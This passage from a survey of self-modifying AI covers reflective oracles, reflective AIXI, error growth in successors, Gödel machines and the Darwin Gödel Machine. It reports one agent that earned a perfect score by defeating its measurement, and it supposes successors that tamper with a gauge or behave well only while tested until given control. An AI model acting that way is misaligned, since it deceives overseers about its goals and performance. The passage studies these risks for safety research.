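Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, explain why a halting oracle doesn't solve this. A halting oracle is an idealised device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop. A machine with this oracle could approximate AIXI's predictions as closely as we like, but the oracle can't answer questions about machines that use it, because they aren't ordinary programs. A stronger oracle could answer those questions, but not questions about machines that use the stronger oracle. As with the theories T, T+1 and T+2, each agent can reason only about agents on lower levels.

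One oracle that predicts even the programs that consult it would be better. But a program could ask this oracle what the program will output and then output the opposite, so any definite answer would be wrong.

The same problem comes up when two agents try to outguess each other. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that make no random choices and can predict each other perfectly. If the first shows heads, the second will show tails, but then the first would have predicted this and shown tails too. No pair of choices is consistent with both predictions. If each program tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes.

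### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the contradiction by letting the oracle answer some questions at random. Each question names a program M and a probability p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. M may flip coins and consult the same oracle. If M always stops and outputs 0 or 1, a reflective oracle must follow two rules:

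- If M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, the answer is yes.
- If M outputs 1 with a probability less than p, the answer is no.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random.

Now suppose M queries the oracle about whether M itself will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

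1. Suppose q is less than ½. Then M outputs 1 with a probability greater than ½, so the oracle must always answer yes. But then q is 1, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose q is greater than ½. Then M outputs 1 with a probability less than ½, so the oracle must always answer no. But then q is 0, which is again a contradiction.
3. So q is exactly ½. M outputs 1 half the time, and the rules permit the oracle to answer at random.

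The reflection principle for probabilities avoids its paradoxes in a similar way, by leaving the borderline case open.

The rules need a small change for programs that may never stop. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes when p is below 0.3 and no when p is above 0.5. When p is between the two, the oracle has some freedom in how it answers, which amounts to dividing the remaining 0.2 probability between the two outputs.

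### Why a reflective oracle exists

The proof by Fallenstein and colleagues uses two infinite tables. The first gives, for every question, the probability that the oracle answers yes. The second gives, for every program, the probability that it outputs 1. Each table puts conditions on the other:

- The entry for a question about M and p must be 1 if M's entry in the second table is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, the entry can be anything from 0 to 1.
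- The entry for a program must fit its next step of computation. If the program stops, the entry is its output. If it flips a fair coin, the entry is the average of the entries for the two states it might be in afterwards. If it consults the oracle, the entry is again an average, weighted by the first table.

For any pair of tables, these conditions determine a set of acceptable new pairs. If a pair belongs to its own set, its first table describes a reflective oracle. As in the proof for reflective probabilities, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists, here in a version for infinitely many dimensions. The theorem applies because the first condition leaves the borderline case open.

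The proof doesn't construct a reflective oracle, and many exist. If a program never stops and never outputs anything, different oracles can give it completely different probabilities.

### Making decisions with one question

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let U₀ and U₁ be their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability

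(U₁ − U₀ + 1) / 2

The probability that E outputs 1 is greater than ½ exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than ½, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. For example, suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, with utilities 1 and 0.75. Then E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the answer is no and the agent takes action 0.

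E simulates the world under each action, including any other agents in it. This doesn't cause an endless regress, because each of those agents asks the oracle a single question and then acts.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that when such agents meet, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads half the time. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

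The equilibrium can be bad, as in the problem with the red and green buttons, where pressing green in both rounds earns $10 and pressing red in both earns $5. With some reflective oracles the agent presses green twice, and with others it presses red twice, because switching to green in just one round would earn nothing. The agent that presses red twice predicts its later self perfectly but would still prefer to force it to press green.

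### How reflective AIXI works

The agents described so far know which world they are in. Reflective AIXI has to learn this, and its hypotheses are all the programs that can flip coins and consult the oracle.

Some of these programs may never stop, so the agent doesn't run them. It uses the oracle to imitate them. Suppose a program M outputs 1 with probability 0.7. The agent asks about p = 0.5 and flips a fair coin. On heads, it outputs the answer it got, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. On tails, it asks about p = 0.75 if the answer was yes, or p = 0.25 if it was no, and flips again, halving the range each time. For M, the questions concern 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.6875 and so on, and the answers begin yes, no, yes, yes. The agent therefore outputs 1 with probability

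½ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = 0.7.

The imitation stops with probability 1, even if M doesn't.

Reflective AIXI combines these imitations, weighted by its confidence in each program. The combination is itself a program that consults the oracle, so it is one of the agent's hypotheses. The agent can therefore consider worlds that contain other agents like itself. In one example from the talk by Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, the world always produces whichever bit the predictor considers less likely. The predictor learns to give each bit a probability of ½, which is correct because the oracle's random answers then determine the bit.

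### Learning to predict other learners

Game theorists had been looking for agents of this kind since the 1990s. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises these probabilities as evidence arrives. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players of an endlessly repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", which means roughly that each player gives positive probability to what the others will actually do. It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who consider every strategy in the set possible.

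*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example of how easily this fails. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a Bayesian player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until step t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", where t can be infinite. The player will then play one of these strategies itself. But if we add "copy the other player's last move" to the set, the player's best response may no longer be in it.

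The set of strategies that a program can carry out with a reflective oracle solves the problem. It includes every computable strategy and the best responses of Bayesian agents who consider every strategy in the set possible.

A grain of truth isn't enough for agents to learn to play well if they don't know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents playing matching pennies without knowing it. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always shows heads. The second wins only a third of the rounds, although it could win all of them by showing tails, tails, heads. It never tries this because it started out nearly certain that it would get no more rewards if it ever showed tails. The first agent has a similar belief, so neither learns to play better.

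Thompson sampling avoids this. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as though that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds for irreversible decisions, because it compares the agent's behaviour with the best that is still possible after what has already happened. An agent that floods a valley while testing a false hypothesis can still satisfy the theorem if it behaves well afterwards.

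In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) fill a gap in the earlier work, which had not fully proved that its agents meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. They show that purely Bayesian players come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game whose payoffs they know. The players don't need to use Thompson sampling or know that the others are Bayesian.

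Wyeth and colleagues apply the same methods to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own later actions, as it would another agent's, instead of planning them. It picks the present action that leads to the most reward if those predictions are right. A1 is in a similar position, since it also has to act before it knows what its later self will do. Earlier work on Self-AIXI assumed that the agent's actual strategy is among those it considers possible, but didn't describe a set of strategies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues describe one, but the argument that Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI also needs a technical condition that, they say, nobody has proved for any choice of strategies and environments.

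### What these agents can compute

No program can calculate a reflective oracle's answers. If one could, another program could calculate the answer to a question about itself and then reliably do the opposite.

Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are computable in the limit. At stage k, their method fills in a table with approximate answers to the first k questions, runs the programs in those questions for k steps, and rejects the table if it already breaks the rules. Each table must refine the one before. If no refinement works, the search goes back and changes an earlier table. Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so its table changes only finitely often, and the answers converge.

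In general, nobody can tell how far the search has got. Stage 10 already has about 10^30 possible tables, although the search has to consider only those that refine the current one.

Reflective AIXI is in one respect easier to approximate than the original. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not computable even in the limit, though a version that comes within any chosen margin of the best expected reward is. Reflective AIXI doesn't have to determine whether two actions are exactly equally good, because the oracle can break ties at random, so with a suitable oracle its exact strategy is computable in the limit.

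A limited oracle can be computable. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for a finite set of questions, one can construct a game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers. This works if the programs call the oracle only on questions from the set, and only a limited number of times. For 1000 questions and at most 10 calls per program, the game has 21,000 players. Any method of finding Nash equilibria can compute the answers, but no known method is fast for all games.

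The forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* limits running time instead. Each question comes with a number n, and the oracle must be accurate only about programs that finish within a time limit f(n). The post also forbids a program to ask questions with a larger n than the one it was given. Without this rule, a program could write down a huge number in a few steps and use it as the n for its question. The program it asks about could do the same, and the chain could soon simulate any program.

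These oracles are computable, but they can't answer questions about programs that run past the limit. The post's author thought the oracles could probably support a reflective version of AIXItl, a variant of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, but didn't construct one. The convergence results of Leike, Wyeth and their colleagues are for unlimited oracles. A bounded agent would also have to compute the oracle's answers before it had to act.

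### Why modelling an equal is not enough

Reflective oracles meet part of the naturalistic principle, because an agent learns about other agents as part of the world. They don't meet the Vingean principle, because A1 can find the probability that A0 takes each action in each situation, to any accuracy it likes. A1 judges A0 by these predictions and doesn't need an argument about how A0 chooses. A1 also has no reason to want a successor that thinks better, because it can ask the oracle any question that A0 could.

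A1 can't model a successor more powerful than itself. Leike and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle can't serve as a halting oracle, so an A0 equipped with a halting oracle could answer questions that A1 can't. Any successor that someone could actually build is an ordinary program, and A1 has hypotheses about all ordinary programs. But A1 is then far more powerful than A0, whereas Vingean reflection is about an agent whose successor is smarter than it is. A time limit makes both agents more like real machines but leaves the same gap. If A1's oracle covers programs that run for up to a million steps, it can't answer questions about an A0 that needs ten million.

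Even equals can model each other this way only if they share an oracle. If two agents face the red and green buttons with different oracles, one may expect both to press red while the other expects both to press green, so they press different buttons and earn nothing. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that separate agents share an oracle. They find the assumption more sensible for a single agent that predicts itself and its surroundings, and speculate that it might also suit members of a common culture. A1 could perhaps give its oracle to A0, but if A1 wants A0 as a successor because A0 reasons differently, A0 may have no use for that oracle.

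In their talk, Fallenstein and colleagues stressed that the real world contains no reflective oracles. They expected real systems that predict other predictors to be uncertain about mathematical facts, but reflective AIXI has no such uncertainty about its equals.

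## Self-modification with limited computing power

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent's rewrites of itself do no harm as judged by its original goal, but their theorem covers only agents that always choose the best action. An agent with limited time to think sometimes chooses worse actions, and this is also its main reason for wanting a smarter successor. Tětek and colleagues therefore kept the model, in which every action also selects the policy for the next step, but let the agent make mistakes.

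### How a tiny mistake can grow

In their version, the agent receives between 0 and 1 unit of utility per step and discounts later utility. With a discount factor of 0.9, its discounted total from any step onwards is at most 10 units. An ε-optimizer is an agent whose choices give it at most ε less utility than the best it could do. Let ε be 0.01, a thousandth of the maximum total.

Suppose the agent earns 1 unit for every step in which a reservoir doesn't overflow. It could install a successor that keeps the reservoir safe for 66 steps and then lets it overflow forever. At step 1, the rewards after step 66 are worth only 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096. The agent therefore loses less than 0.01 by installing this successor and still counts as an ε-optimizer. But at step 67, the version in control loses all 10 units that it could still have earned.

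In general, write γ for the discount factor and δ for the loss from step t onwards. At step 1 this loss counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ. The first agent's choices can't cost more than ε, so γᵗ⁻¹δ ≤ ε, which gives

δ ≤ ε / γᵗ⁻¹

The bound on the agent's loss grows exponentially with t until it reaches the largest possible loss. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent's loss can come within a factor of γ of this bound.

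The bound also holds only on average over what the agent might observe. If some first percept has probability 1 in 1000, the agent could install a successor that fails forever after that percept. The expected loss is 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, but if the percept occurs, the failure starts at step 2.

An agent that can't modify itself doesn't deteriorate in this way. It uses the same decision procedure at step 67 as at step 1, and Tětek and colleagues assume that this procedure's choices are never more than ε worse than the best one. A self-modifying agent may have replaced that procedure with one whose errors have no such limit. Its only protection is the judgement of its first version, which gives almost no weight to distant losses.

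If the discounting reflects what the designers want, they have lost only 0.01 by their own standard. The problem is serious if they care about later steps as much as earlier ones and discounted them only to make planning manageable. A discount factor closer to 1 postpones the failure. With γ = 0.99 and the same relative error, the reservoir could overflow after about 690 steps.

### Errors that do not grow

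Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong information. The table shows the worst cases for a discount factor of 0.9:

| What is imperfect | Size of the error | Largest loss from any step onwards | Can it grow through self-modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of actions | At most 0.01 below the best total at step 1 | 0.01 at step 1, all 10 units by step 67 | Yes |
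| Utility function | At most 0.01 per step | 0.2 of 10 units | No |
| Predictions | At most 1 percentage point for any next event | Less than 2 of 10 units | No |
| Patience | Discount factor 0.9 where 0.99 is correct | About 87 of 100 units | No |

An agent with a wrong utility function misjudges each policy's total utility by at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. It may overrate a bad policy by 0.1 and underrate the best one by 0.1, so it can lose up to 0.2. This loss doesn't grow because the theorem for perfect agents still applies when we judge the agent by its own utility function and beliefs. By that standard, it never makes a harmful modification, so all its later versions act as well as the first and have the same error.

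Impatience can make an agent lose value even though the impatience doesn't grow. Suppose the agent can earn 1 unit per step either for the next seven steps only or for every step after those seven. With a discount factor of 0.9, the early units are worth 5.2 and the late ones 4.8, so the agent takes the early ones. With the correct factor of 0.99, the early units are worth 6.8 and the late ones 93.2.

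These results require the error in the utility function to be small for *every* history. They don't cover a stated goal that scores ordinary plans correctly but gives a huge score to one worthless plan in a million. If an agent combines several imperfections, even a tiny error in its choices can allow exponential growth.

Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every agent will deteriorate like this. Their agent can make any modification at any step, and no person can correct it. They suggest studying whether an agent that knew it was fallible would be more reluctant to modify itself. This knowledge might not help in their model, because the agent could also make mistakes when reasoning about its mistakes.

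### How reliable each hand-over has to be

Rare accidents also add up over a long line of successors. If each of 1000 hand-overs independently keeps the goal with probability 0.999, all of them keep it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. After 5000 hand-overs, that probability is below 0.01.

The result is very different if the error rate falls. Suppose the nth hand-over loses the goal with probability 0.001/n². The chance that the goal survives is then

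(1 − 0.001)(1 − 0.001/4)(1 − 0.001/9) … ≈ 1 − 0.001 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≈ 0.998

however many hand-overs follow. In general, a goal has a positive chance of surviving forever only if the error rates have a finite sum. Any constant error rate eventually loses it.

If error rates must fall this fast, the tenth hand-over can fail only once in 100,000 times and the hundredth only once in 10 million, so later agents must be far more reliable than earlier ones. They may be better at checking designs, but the designs will also be more complicated. Proofs can avoid this problem, because valid proofs from true axioms have an error rate of zero.

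### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a self-modifying program around this idea. A Gödel machine runs a problem solver, such as an ordinary learning algorithm, alongside a program that searches for proofs. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its utility function, the resources computation uses and whatever its designers know about the environment.

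The machine searches for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds such a pair, it switches. The new program can replace any part of the old one, including the proof search.

The machine rewrites its code only if it can prove that doing so now is better than keeping the present code and continuing to search. Suppose its present code is worth 10 units without further changes, and a rewrite would raise this to 12. If the present code would soon find another rewrite worth 15, keeping the present code is worth nearly 15, so the machine can't prove that the first rewrite is better. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, given the machine's axioms, its resources and its initial way of searching.

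To save time, the machine tests programs that generate proofs instead of going through all proofs in order of length, since a short program can produce a long but regular proof. Schmidhuber shows that this search is as fast as possible up to a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous. The machine could reduce it by rewriting its search, but first it would have to find the proof that justifies the change with the slow version.

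Schmidhuber acknowledges that a machine with limited resources can't benefit from improvements whose value it can't prove within those limits. He adds that if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof at all, "humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt improvements without proof, because they have tried them and seen them work.

### What Löb's theorem adds

The limits Schmidhuber discusses arise because some true statements have no proof. The Löbian obstacle is a further limit. Suppose the machine considers replacing its proof search with a faster one that uses the same theory T. The faster search seems valuable because it will find good rewrites sooner. But if the machine knows only that T will have proved those rewrites useful, it needs T's soundness schema to conclude that they are useful.

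Schmidhuber's argument that each rewrite is optimal doesn't help the machine here, because it too assumes that what the machine proves is true.

Improvements that the machine can check directly, such as a faster sorting routine, avoid the obstacle. The machine could even replace its proof search this way, if the new version made the same decisions at the same moments but left more time for the problem solver. The obstacle affects improvements that are valuable because of later improvements, and a long line of ever smarter successors depends on such improvements. If the length of proofs is limited, the machine can prove that short proofs are reliable, but its own proof of this must be about as long as that limit or longer.

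### Replacing proofs with tests

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a workable Gödel machine could not be built until powerful agents based on large language models arrived. The Gödel machine's best-known descendant does not use proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that proving a change beneficial is impossible in practice. For example, whether a new tool helps a programming agent depends on how the agent's language model happens to use it.

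Their agents each consist of a language model and ordinary Python code that gives the model tools and instructions. Only the Python code changes. The first agent has just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats the following loop:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of all working agents so far. Agents with high scores and few children are more likely to be picked, but every agent has a chance.
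2. The parent studies the records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. One of its ancestors had improved the editing tool so it could replace a single passage instead of a whole file. Other useful changes included making several attempts at a task and asking a model to choose the best.

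Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three simpler ones:

| System | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (several programming languages) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The first agent makes all modifications | 39% | 28% |
| Always modify the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| Always modify the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

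On SWE-bench Verified, 19 of the 30 points gained remain even if the first agent makes all the modifications. Letting improved agents make them adds the other 11. The archive matters more. Only about 51% of the new agents in the full system could still edit code, and the archive lets the system return to an earlier agent when a bad change would otherwise handicap everything after it. A1 has no such protection if it hands over a reservoir permanently.

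The scores probably overstate the gains somewhat. The system picks its best agent from many noisy results, so the top score probably reflects luck as well as ability. The best agent solved 38% of a sample of 50 Polyglot tasks, but 30.7% of the full benchmark. Three runs on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7% on the sample, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs for SWE-bench Verified, where one run takes about two weeks.

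Some improvements also worked with other language models. The agent developed on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.5% when it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19% for the first agent with that model. But the agent developed on Polyglot with o3-mini did only slightly better than the first agent when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scoring 33.3% compared with 32%.

SWE-bench Verified has serious defects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently. In 59.4% of these, the tests or the problem descriptions had material faults. Some tests required a function name that the problem description didn't mention. OpenAI also found that three newer models could reproduce solutions or problem details from memory. Epoch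 AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI didn't check the model that Zhang and colleagues used, so that model may also have been trained on some of the solutions. But their first and last agents used the same unchanged model, so memorization alone can't easily explain the gain. It is less clear how well an agent that scores 50% would program outside the benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues report that, in a separate experiment, one agent earned a perfect score by defeating the measurement instead of fixing the problem it was meant to measure.

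### What tests can show about a successor's goal

Tests fit the Vingean principle well in one respect, because A1 can test A0 without predicting its actions, as long as A1 can recognise success. For example, A1 can give A0 large numbers to factor and check the answers by multiplying the factors. Tests can also reveal that A0 has the wrong goal, if A0 does something an agent with the right goal would not do.

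Passing tests is weaker evidence that the goal is right. If A0 passes all of 3000 independent tests, A1 can be about 95% confident that A0 fails less than once in 1000 situations. For the same confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 10 million, A1 would need A0 to pass about 30 million tests. These figures apply only if later situations resemble the tests.

Suppose one successor's goal is for the reservoir to be safe, while another's is for the water gauge to read "safe". If neither can tamper with the gauge, both operate the floodgates in the same way and pass the same tests. Their behaviour differs once A0 finds a way to tamper with the gauge, which a smarter successor is more likely to do. A successor with the wrong goal may also recognise that it is being tested and behave well until A1 has handed over control.

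Programming benchmarks measure ability and provide even less evidence about goals. Zhang and colleagues warn that if their tests leave out something people want, such as safety, the self-modification loop could make the resulting faults worse with each generation. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the changes, and found no harmful behaviour. They also suggest giving such a system an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and stop the rest.

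In their system, the rules for maintaining the archive and picking parents are already fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure for making modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of all of an agent's descendants. This is closer to A1's question, because A1 also has to care about what A0 will build. But the measure still concerns performance, so a line of capable agents with the wrong goal could score well.

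AI developers already use their models to help build later ones. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic reports that its Claude models write 80% of its code and that human review has become the bottleneck. Developers commonly publish benchmark scores with new models, and OpenAI also measures programming ability as part of its framework for tracking risks. Code review provides evidence about particular pieces of code, and benchmarks provide evidence about what a model can do, but neither proves that a new model will keep a goal.

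### Modifications that carry proofs

Amin argues that proof is now practical enough to try again. She divides a self-modifying system into three parts. The substrate is the part that changes, the proposer suggests changes, and the gate accepts or rejects them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the substrate is the agent's code, the proposer is a language model, and the gate is a set of tests. Amin's own example uses a proof checker as the gate.

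Two developments make her optimistic. Proof checkers can now handle large programs while the part that people have to trust stays small. Language models can write both a proposed change and its proof, so they can serve as the untrusted suggester in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's design.

Amin also separates the rule each change must satisfy from the guarantee that follows for the whole system. In her example, each change must leave all existing results unchanged. If every change does this, so does any sequence of them, and the guarantee still holds after a million changes. With tests, each change would carry a small chance of error, and these chances would add up.

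The guarantee is limited to what the designers can state precisely. "Existing programs give the same results" is precise, but it would also exclude a change that corrects a wrong result. For an agent that depends on a language model, nobody can yet write down a condition that means "this model will pursue our goal", let alone prove it. Proofs can still protect parts of such a system, like the code that limits which files an agent can change. Amin's list of open problems includes determining which kinds of system can't work with which kinds of gate.

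### Does the problem need its own solution?

Paul Christiano argues in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* that the first capable AI systems could handle their successors without a special theory. Suppose an AI, A1, shares our values and estimates every quantity as well as we do. One of those quantities is how good the world would be with a successor, A0, in it. A1 won't predictably overestimate or underestimate this, so it will give the right weight to the risk that A0 abandons the goal. People would then need to make only A1 safe. *The AI AI safety problem* (2020) makes a similar argument by induction and adds that an AI's values may be simpler than ours, and so easier to preserve.

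Estimating as well as people do may not be good enough. If people can't tell whether A0 will keep the goal, A1 can't either. Christiano replies that A1 would know this and proceed cautiously. This would slow it down, and less careful competitors might overtake it. But A1 could do the research needed to make its successors more reliable, and Christiano doubts that people would save much time by doing this research in advance.

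Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, expects even more caution. He argues that AI systems able to improve themselves will likely avoid creating more capable successors because they will fear them for the same reasons people do. He allows that some systems might not recognise the danger, and that others might solve the problem and improve themselves safely. Systems that solved it would keep their own goals, which helps people only if those goals were already good.

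The theorems of Tětek and colleagues support part of Christiano's argument. Small errors in A1's beliefs or values don't grow through self-modification if A1 always makes the best choice by its own standard. But if its choices are even slightly worse than the best and it discounts the future, A1 may install a successor that fails disastrously later. Christiano's A1 shares our values, so it would discount the future only as much as we do. A real system that discounts more heavily to save computation wouldn't share our values in this respect.

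Christiano and Fallenstein also disagree about the number of hand-overs. Fallenstein worried about billions of small changes. Christiano points out that ten changes, each improving efficiency by 30%, together multiply it by more than 13, which soon makes the earlier design work obsolete. He therefore thinks in terms of tens of changes, with small ones combined into batches. If each of ten changes keeps the goal with probability 0.999, all ten keep it with probability of about 0.99.

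The improved agent will build successors too, so this argument works only if later changes are safer than earlier ones. Suppose every ten changes also make the error rate 13 times smaller. Then the probability that the goal survives any number of changes is about 0.989. If the error rate stays at 0.001, the probability falls to 0.37 after 1000 changes, as before. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether agents become more reliable as quickly as they become more capable.

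Christiano gives several reasons to expect few serious errors. A bug that changes an agent's goal but leaves it working almost normally is much rarer than an ordinary bug. Earlier versions can watch their successors at work, and related changes tend to fail together. He also argues that improbable bugs matter most when an adversary is looking for them, and AI design generally has no adversary. The Darwin Gödel Machine had no adversary either, but its search for high scores still found a weakness in a measure.

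Another worry is that the designers might leave out a valid way of reasoning. A1 would then regard that reasoning as mistaken and build successors that also reject it. Christiano expects a capable agent to adopt any way of reasoning that leads to accurate predictions, much as people developed logic and arithmetic. He also thinks an agent should treat its own judgement as strong evidence, like the opinion of a wise colleague, but let new facts overturn it. People trust themselves because of their track record, not because of an axiom that their beliefs are true.

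This kind of trust avoids the Löbian obstacle, but it relies on a track record. Like a test, a track record is good evidence only about cases similar to those it covers, and handing permanent control to a much smarter successor may be unlike any decision the agent has already made.
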